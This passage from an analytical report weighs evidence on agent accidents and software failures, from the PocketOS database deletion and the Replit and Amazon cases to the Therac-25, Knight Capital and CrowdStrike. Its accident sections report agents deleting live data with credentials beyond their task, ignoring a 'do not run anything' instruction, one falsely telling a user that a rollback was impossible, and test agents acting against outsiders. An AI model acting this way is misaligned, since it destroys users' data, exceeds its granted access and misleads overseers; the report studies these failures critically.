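Anthropic also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

Claude made these classifications from individual tool calls and their context. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' records. If Claude mislabelled just one reversible action in 125 as irreversible, that would account for the entire 0.8%. Claude could also miss irreversible actions, since a command to delete a file may look the same whether or not a backup exists. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations.

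Anthropic sampled single calls, so the share of runs that include an irreversible action is unknown. If these actions were spread evenly across calls, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as customer service, and most coding runs may include none. Long coding runs also contribute many calls to the sample, which may make irreversible actions look rarer than they are in other work.

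Most irreversible actions, such as emails to customers, presumably do no harm. The rate of irreversible mistakes is the share of actions that are irreversible (0.8%) multiplied by the chance that such an action is wrong, which Anthropic didn't measure. If that chance were one in a thousand, agents would make eight irreversible mistakes per million actions.

The mix of work is also changing. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of agent actions of a given kind in early 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to the share at the end of the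 year.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

None of these records shows what would have happened without agents. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) estimated this for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, for Cursor's optional configuration files and treated the date a project first added one as its adoption date. They found 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had no such files and had developed in a similar way over the six months before adoption.

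Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = change in the adopting projects − change in the comparison projects.

Suppose a project that adopts Cursor goes from 100 warnings to 150, while similar projects go from 100 to 115. The estimated effect is 35 extra warnings, since 15 would have appeared anyway. Projects in the study adopted Cursor in different months, so the researchers used projects without Cursor, including some that adopted it later, to predict how each adopter would have developed without it.

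In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and a further analysis suggested that they slowed later work.

The method assumes that, without Cursor, adopters would have developed like the comparison projects. That may be wrong if teams tend to adopt Cursor just before a period of intense work, which would explain part of the first month's burst. Some comparison projects may also have used Cursor without adding the optional file, which would make Cursor's effects look smaller than they were.

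More code usually comes with more warnings, so the 30% increase in warnings doesn't necessarily mean more per line. The rise in complexity is harder to explain by the amount of code, because it remained significant when He and colleagues accounted for the speed of development. Neither measure counts failures, since a warning may point to code that never causes trouble, and complex code may work well until somebody has to change it.

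Most of these projects were also small, with a median of three contributors. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, so current agents may have a very different effect.

He and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which projects accepted 83.8% of the 567 changes that Claude Code had proposed. Code can grow more complex even when projects accept most changes, because reviewers judge one change at a time and can miss a small increase in each.

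### Releases that need repair

Companies often track their change failure rate, which is the share of software releases that cause a problem and need repair, for example by going back to the previous version. If a team has to repair 10 of its 200 releases, its rate is 5%.

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who work in software, uses the change failure rate as one of its standard measures. Its 2025 survey associated AI use with faster delivery, a reversal from the year before, but still associated it with more unstable delivery, the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports. DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report more instability.

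This result is hard to convert into a number of failed releases. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the survey measures relative effects, in standard deviations. An effect of, say, 0.1 standard deviations could mean many more extra failures in an industry where companies differ widely than in one where they are much alike. The data are also self-reported. Teams with unstable software might turn to AI for help, which would produce the same association.

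Larger releases could raise the change failure rate even if AI code were no worse than human code. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a problem, a release with one change fails 1% of the time, and a release with ten changes fails 9.6% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that code changes are getting larger. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own 2026 measurements, in which AI was associated with 51% larger pull requests, 16% more pull requests per developer and 243% more incidents per pull request. If these averages can be combined, incidents roughly quadrupled per developer but only slightly more than doubled per line of code.

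Faros sells tools for tracking this sort of data. The increase it reports in incidents is much larger than the 54% increase it reports in bugs per developer, possibly because companies now log incidents more thoroughly. Even so, its figures are more recent than those of DORA and of He and colleagues, and they suggest that the quality problems persist.

### Outages that managers link to AI

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging software. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% reported at least one "production incident or service outage linked to" AI coding tools at their organisation in the previous six months.

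"Linked to" is weaker than "caused by", and a production incident can be much less serious than an outage, since a slow page that affected a few customers might count. The sponsor also has an interest in showing that AI code needs debugging. The sample leaves out small companies and simple software.

Even if every answer was accurate, 81% is the share of companies, not of releases or hours, that had an incident, and a company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty. The survey result is therefore consistent with very different incident rates per change. If incidents occurred at random and at the same rate everywhere, 81% of companies would have at least one when the average was about 1.7 per company. That would be about one incident for every 60 AI-assisted changes if each company made 100 in the six months, or one for every 6,000 if each made 10,000.

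The survey result would also be possible if AI code were exactly as reliable as human code. According to DX's *AI in engineering*, AI now writes more than half of merged code. If AI wrote half of each company's code and caused half of its incidents, an average of one incident of any kind every eight weeks would be enough for 81% of companies to report at least one linked to AI within six months. To show that AI had made incidents more frequent, the survey would have needed to count incidents linked to human code too, or to compare companies that use AI with companies that don't.

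The leaders also said that their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. These are managers' estimates, but if the 35% figure is even roughly right, many companies release code that nobody there could quickly repair.

### What is missing from each record

Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which an agent could have failed. Judging whether agents do better or worse than people also requires a comparison group, and someone without a stake in the answer should be able to check the result.

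| Record | Failures and exposure | Comparison group | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Examples of failures, but no number of sessions | None | None published |
| OpenAI's task success rates | Share of tasks completed unaided, without the severity of failures | Earlier months, with a different mix of tasks | None published; an AI classifier judged outcomes |
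| Anthropic's tool calls | Nearly a million actions, but no count of mistakes | None | None published; Claude classified the actions |
| He and colleagues | Warnings and complexity, but no failures in use | 1,380 matched projects | Possible, because the projects are public |
| DORA's survey | Reported instability, in standard deviations | People who use less AI | None; people report on their own work |
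| Undo's survey | Companies with at least one incident, but no number of releases | None | None; managers report on their own companies |

OpenAI could probably fill the first gap in its data with little work, because its new monitor already reads whole sessions. It could roughly estimate the rate of attempted violations from the number of sessions, the number of times the monitor paused one, and the share of false alarms. Comparing agents with people would take more work, since few companies record every command their employees run.

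## Reported accidents caused by agents

An accident report describes one event in which an agent did damage. It usually comes from the person who suffered the loss or a company held responsible for it. These reports often include details that usage records lack, such as whose credentials the agent used and why nobody stopped it. But the people and companies involved often disagree about what happened.

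### How PocketOS lost its database

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding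 and removing web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage.

The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so the command deleted both.

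The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data. On Sunday evening, Railway restored the database from off-site copies that it keeps in case it loses a data centre.

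### Where the accounts differ

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports less than an hour, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports two days. All three could be roughly right, because the two shorter times start when Cooper stepped in and the longest starts at the deletion.

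Computing also describes a 30-hour outage, but according to Crane's post, PocketOS had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. By then its customers were already working again from the old backup, with three months of data missing.

Sources disagree on whether Railway recovered all the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has everything, and Crane also announced that Railway had recovered the data. The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remains, but it may have taken this from Crane's first post, which described the situation before the recovery. Railway's account seems more likely, since Crane had little reason to understate the loss.

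Crane wrote that users couldn't limit a Railway token to one kind of operation or one environment. Abdelwahab replied that Railway does offer narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious on its website.

They also disagree about who was to blame. Cooper called the incident a case of "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action. Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway, while many people on X blamed PocketOS for giving an agent such access. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway now delays deletions made by this route for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

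### Two other deletions

Fortune reported a similar accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, which runs a software development platform. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function couldn't restore the data. Lemkin got the data back, but if he had believed the agent, its false report could have done more harm than the deletion.

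Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had assigned the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock options, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten jobs went well.

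The last job was to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the live files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed most of the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The agent immediately told the developer that it had broken something, but there was no remote backup.

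### Two cases in which companies deny that AI was the cause

In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services went down for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Financial Times, 2026) linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, based on employees' accounts. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. According to PC Gamer, one source called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening.

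Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, the company also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

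These accounts are compatible. Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The agent decided to delete the environment and its excessive access allowed it to, so either narrower permissions or a better decision would have prevented the outage. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review.

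The other case may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted a fully edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4 then investigated and found that a person had made the mistake, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but the programme needs a complete re-edit. TV4 has postponed the premiere from 22 November (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*) to 2027.

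TV4 isn't a neutral party, but its investigation is better evidence than a newspaper's account based on sources, so this case shouldn't count as an agent accident unless new evidence emerges. If TV4 is right, the case also shows that a person can cause this kind of loss when a backup fails.

### A test that reached outsiders

All of these losses fell on the agent's own users or their customers, but in July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, acted against outsiders. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI reports that staff found an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and stopped all related tests. The institute isn't aware of any real-world harm but calls the episode a serious security incident, according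 to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. They had access to the live internet, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The institute says this combination doesn't reflect how the public can use such models.

This is the only one of these cases with a reported number of runs. According to the institute's figures, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

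The models acted against outsiders in ten of 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in at most two runs, so Mythos 5 must account for at least eight. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute tested seven models. If the runs were split equally, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in roughly half of its runs. That would be an alarming rate for this challenge under these conditions, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary coding work with the filters on.

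### The agent's error and the design around it

| Case | Trigger | Permission the agent held | Missing safeguard | Speed | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch in staging | Token for the whole hosting account | Delay or confirmation before deletion; separate backups | 9 seconds | Live database and the backups stored with it | About two days later, probably in full |
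| Replit | Empty query results, by the agent's own account | Access to the live database | Separation of test and live data | Seconds, by the agent's own account | Records on 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | User restored the data |
| 48,218 files | Clearing out a test copy | Access to the developer's live files | Check for junctions; remote backup | 103 seconds | Working files and their stored history | None reported |
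| Amazon | Problem that engineers left to the agent | Its operator's, broader than expected | Second person's approval | Not published | One service in one region for 13 hours | Service restored |
| Television series | Disputed | Disputed | Working backup | Not published | Edited season | Re-edit from raw footage |
| UK test | Cybersecurity challenge | Live internet access | Filters, switched off for the test | Not published | No known harm | None needed, as far as is known |

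In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token meant for something else, deleted a storage volume without finding out what was in it, and didn't ask first. Those were the agent's errors, but Railway's design made them far more damaging. If the agent had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it.

The accident with the 48,218 files followed the same pattern. A deletion that began in a test area reached live data because the agent didn't account for how the two were connected. If the developer had kept a remote copy, they might have lost only an afternoon.

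An agent's harness can also be at fault. Crane's post describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. The model disobeyed the user, and the harness failed to enforce the restriction. A more obedient model would have followed the instruction, but the bug would have remained for the next time a model disobeyed.

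### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent admitting "on the record" that it knew the rules and broke them.

But a confession like this is new text the model generates in reply to a question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that such text reflects patterns in the training data and the conversation so far, and that agents may also say what is likely to please the user. An angry question after a disaster makes an apology likely, whatever caused the deletion.

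Parts of the agent's confession can be checked. The log of the run should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, but it can't confirm that the agent "guessed". The agent also confessed to breaking a rule in its instructions, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive Git commands, and the deletion wasn't a Git command. The agent may well have broken a broader rule.

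The Replit case gives a stronger reason to doubt an agent's account of its own motives. The agent wrote that it had panicked at the empty query results, but it also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could test the claim about the rollback but not the one about panic, and nothing suggests that the agent was more reliable about its motives than about the database.

### What the cases can show

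One well-documented accident is enough to prove that agents can cause a particular kind of harm. When Crane first reported the deletion, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The accident showed that it was possible, and Railway could block such deletions without knowing how often agents had made them.

None of these reports gives an accident rate for everyday use. Crane lists several earlier accidents with Cursor and calls them a clear pattern, but doesn't say how many runs Cursor's users made. In the case of the 48,218 files, one job out of 11 went wrong, but 9% isn't a meaningful estimate of the failure rate. The developer wrote the post because the last job failed, and developers whose jobs all went well had no such reason to write one.

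The number of published accidents depends on three quantities:

published accidents = runs × accidents per run × share of accidents that become public.

Suppose that the number of published accidents doubles in a year while the number of runs grows fivefold. If the share of accidents that gets published stays the same, the accident rate per run has fallen by 60%. If that share has halved because newspapers cover the subject less, the rate has fallen by only 20%. The number of published accidents can even move in the opposite direction from the accident rate.

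For the same reason, these cases don't show whether agents delete more data than people do. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published figures that would let others check.

### Publicity and silence

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within five days, but most people who lose files reach far fewer readers. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user says they asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and it deleted 700 GB from the laptop's main drive. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counts three unrelated reports on Claude Code's official issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026. Nobody seems to have verified these reports, and some of the losses may have had other causes. Still,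 the reports suggest that well-known cases are only a small share of the losses users experience.

Accidents that are sudden and easy to understand also get more publicity. An agent that wipes a database in nine seconds and then apologises is more likely to be reported than one that enters slightly wrong prices for a month, even if the wrong prices cost more. Silent failures can't be reported until somebody discovers them.

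Many articles can still rest on little evidence. InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both took the story of the deleted files from TechRadar, whose source was one Reddit post. Outdated reports also stay online. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* described PocketOS's data as irretrievable, days before the same site reported that Railway had restored it. Prada's article on the television series opens by presenting the agent's deletion as fact, although the line under the headline gives TV4's explanation of human error.

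Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their own accidents. Amazon wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it, and the press learned of it from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without them, the outage might not have appeared on lists of AI accidents. When a case does become public, the company that sells the agent has an interest in blaming the user, while a user with poor backups may prefer to blame the agent.

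### What incident databases add

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects press articles about AI incidents and gives each event a single entry, which helps prevent ten articles about one accident from being counted as ten accidents. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could have. It sorts entries by industry, type of harm and who was affected, so researchers can find similar cases they didn't know about.

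The entries' accuracy depends on the press reports and on the AI that summarises them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* carries a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. Its AI-generated summary describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but doesn't mention the data recovery. It also lists real estate as one of the industries involved, although PocketOS mainly serves car-rental firms. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, is based on three reports and mentions that Railway helped recover the data.

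The number of recorded cases also depends on what a database counts as an AI incident. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classes the December outage as one because the agent's actions were central to it, while noting that Amazon blames user error. This is reasonable, but a database whose editors accepted Amazon's explanation would have one fewer case. Neither collection shows how many times agents were run.

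A company that keeps its agents' logs can search them for accidents that nobody reported. Anthropic did this after Claude reached the open internet in cybersecurity tests that it was told were offline simulations. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

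## How much harm software failures have done

In the AI agent accidents reported so far, people have mostly lost data and time. Failures in ordinary software have killed hundreds of people, lost a trading firm $460 million in 45 minutes and helped convict innocent people of theft. AI agents caused none of these disasters, but software that agents write or operate could fail in some of the same ways, and these cases give an idea of how much harm a single defect can do.

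### Injuries and deaths

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. It could aim a weak electron beam at the patient, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines, according to lecture slides by Feitelson.

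According to the slides, the accidents were caused by race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of events. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made within that time, so it fired the strong beam with no target in the way. Operators who typed slowly never triggered the fault. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, but by the zero-failure bound, 500 treatments without an accident rule out only overdose rates above about 0.6%.

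Earlier models had hardware that blocked the beam in such cases, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software to do this. *The Therac-25 Incidents* recounts that the first safety analysis nevertheless ignored the software, and that investigators at first looked only at the hardware. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the manufacturer blamed a switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The two overdoses in Tyler came the following spring. About ten months after the first accident, a physicist at the hospital worked out with the operator how to reproduce the fault. A different software fault caused the last known overdose.

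According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software is incomplete.

The Boeing 737 MAX's software did what Boeing had specified. A flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had expected pilots to counter such a malfunction within seconds, but had left MCAS out of their manuals.

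Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight, when an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew stop it. The crew's report to the maintenance staff left out important details. After the first crash, an analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and regulators grounded it only after the second crash.

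Leveson and Turner write that accidents involving computers usually come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to plan for a situation, rather than from coding errors. Boeing's accidents fit this pattern. Testing code against its requirements can't reveal errors in the requirements themselves.

### A trading firm and a rocket

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, used software that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 it installed new code for this on its servers, but a technician missed one server and no colleague checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The function should have stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the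 code that tracked how much of the order had been filled and had never retested the function.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how, on 1 August, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

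Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This switched on the old function there too and increased the losses.

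The first Ariane 5 rocket also failed because of old code. It broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a number related to horizontal speed that grew too large for the 16 bits the software allotted to it. The calculation, which served no purpose after lift-off, used code from Ariane 4, a rocket that gained horizontal speed much more slowly.

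The Ariane 5 rocket carried two units to track its motion, in case one failed. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that both failed simultaneously. They ran the same software, so the backup gave no protection against this fault. The main computer then read an error message from one unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. Estimates of the loss of the rocket and its four research satellites start at about $370 million. Testing the units with Ariane 5's own flight path would have exposed the fault on the ground, but nobody had done this.

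### Wrongful convictions

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to self-employed sub-postmasters, who had to replace any money missing from their accounts. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. In one case, the system recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, which made £24,000 appear to be missing.

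The Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. English courts presume that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

Sub-postmasters reported unexplained shortfalls from the early years, but the Post Office insisted that the system was sound. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024. In July 2025, the first volume of the public inquiry's report said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Compensation payments had passed £1 billion by then.

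### One file on millions of computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a new configuration file to its customers' Windows computers. According to its own analysis, the file required the software to read a 21st value when the software had supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

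Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so neither tests nor everyday use had revealed the mismatch. The program that checked new files also had a bug and let this one through. CrowdStrike then released it to all customers without trying it on a small group first.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. Many of them crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, which models insurance risks, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. This figure is a model's estimate, not a sum of reported losses.

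### What sets the scale of the harm

| Case | Copies of the faulty software | What it could do | Time from first harm to a stop | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 11 machines | Fire a radiation beam | About 20 months | No |
| 737 MAX | Hundreds of aircraft | Push the nose down | Four and a half months | No |
| Knight Capital | One server at first | Trade with the firm's money | 45 minutes | No, except by selling at a loss |
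| Ariane 5 | Two units in one rocket | Supply the data for steering | Seconds, with no chance to intervene | No |
| Horizon | More than 10,000 branches | Produce accounts that served as evidence | About 16 years of prosecutions | Partly, by compensation and overturned convictions |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | Crash the operating system | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | Mostly, by repairing each machine |

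CrowdStrike's failure did so much harm largely because it affected 8.5 million computers. If all of them had belonged to the companies in the Parametrix estimate, the loss would have averaged about $640 per computer. Knight, by contrast, lost $460 million after a mistake on one server, because that server could trade without any limit on the amount. A cap on the total value of its positions would have prevented most of the loss, whatever was wrong with the code.

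People can also give a system authority by trusting its output. Horizon couldn't accuse anyone of theft, but the Post Office and the courts treated its accounts as proof. A similar bug would have caused only arguments and some unpaid overtime in a system whose users routinely checked its figures against paper records.

Failures spread when systems are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one quickly affects another, with little time or spare capacity to absorb it. Ariane 5's steering needed fresh data many times a second, so the rocket couldn't survive even a brief interruption. Sub-postmasters, by contrast, could keep serving customers for months while their accounts showed a false balance. This limited the immediate disruption but also gave the Post Office less reason to investigate.

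Stopping a failure quickly doesn't repair the damage it has already done. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file in little over an hour, but the computers that had already crashed couldn't download the replacement by themselves, so repair time determined most of the cost. The outcome at PocketOS likewise depended on the backups.

### Why Horizon lasted so long

Knight lost about $170,000 a second. Compensation of £1 billion for Horizon, spread over the 16 years of prosecutions, comes to about £170,000 a day. By this crude measure, Horizon's faults did damage tens of thousands of times more slowly than Knight's, but unlike Knight's, they led to people being imprisoned.

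One reason for the difference is who bore the loss. Knight was losing its own money and could switch off its own system. Horizon's false shortfalls fell on sub-postmasters, who couldn't inspect or change the software. The Post Office often received money when sub-postmasters paid, so it had little financial incentive to find the bugs.

The Post Office's software errors were also less obvious than Knight's four million unexpected trades, because a shortfall at one village branch looked like carelessness or theft. Each conviction then made the next accusation more believable, because the Post Office could point to its earlier successful prosecutions of supposedly dishonest sub-postmasters. An automatic shutdown triggered by unusual activity would have helped Knight but probably not the sub-postmasters, since each branch's figures looked plausible. The sub-postmasters needed access to the original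 transaction records and an independent investigator who would take their complaints seriously.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency. The timing made many people suspect a common cause. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

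Chance could easily produce such a cluster. If outages big enough for the national news occurred independently, at an average of three a week, about 3% of weeks would have seven or more, and most years would include at least one such week. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first few, so they can end up reporting a minor problem, such as a sign-in failure at a hotel chain, that they would otherwise have ignored.

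Microsoft (2026) dates its outage to 12 November and blames a dormant defect in Windows servers that direct email traffic. Three conditions together triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the company's Teams service had moved to these servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with all three at once.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the failure spread. The defect arrived in a July update that had passed load tests, but those tests concentrated on weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Because the defect was months old, Microsoft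 couldn't quickly fix it with its usual method of reversing a change, so engineers had to write a new update.

Accounts of a failure's cause can change within days. According to Constantin's article, which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, an unrelated problem the day before had removed nearly 14% of capacity. Microsoft's 20 November report instead attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance.

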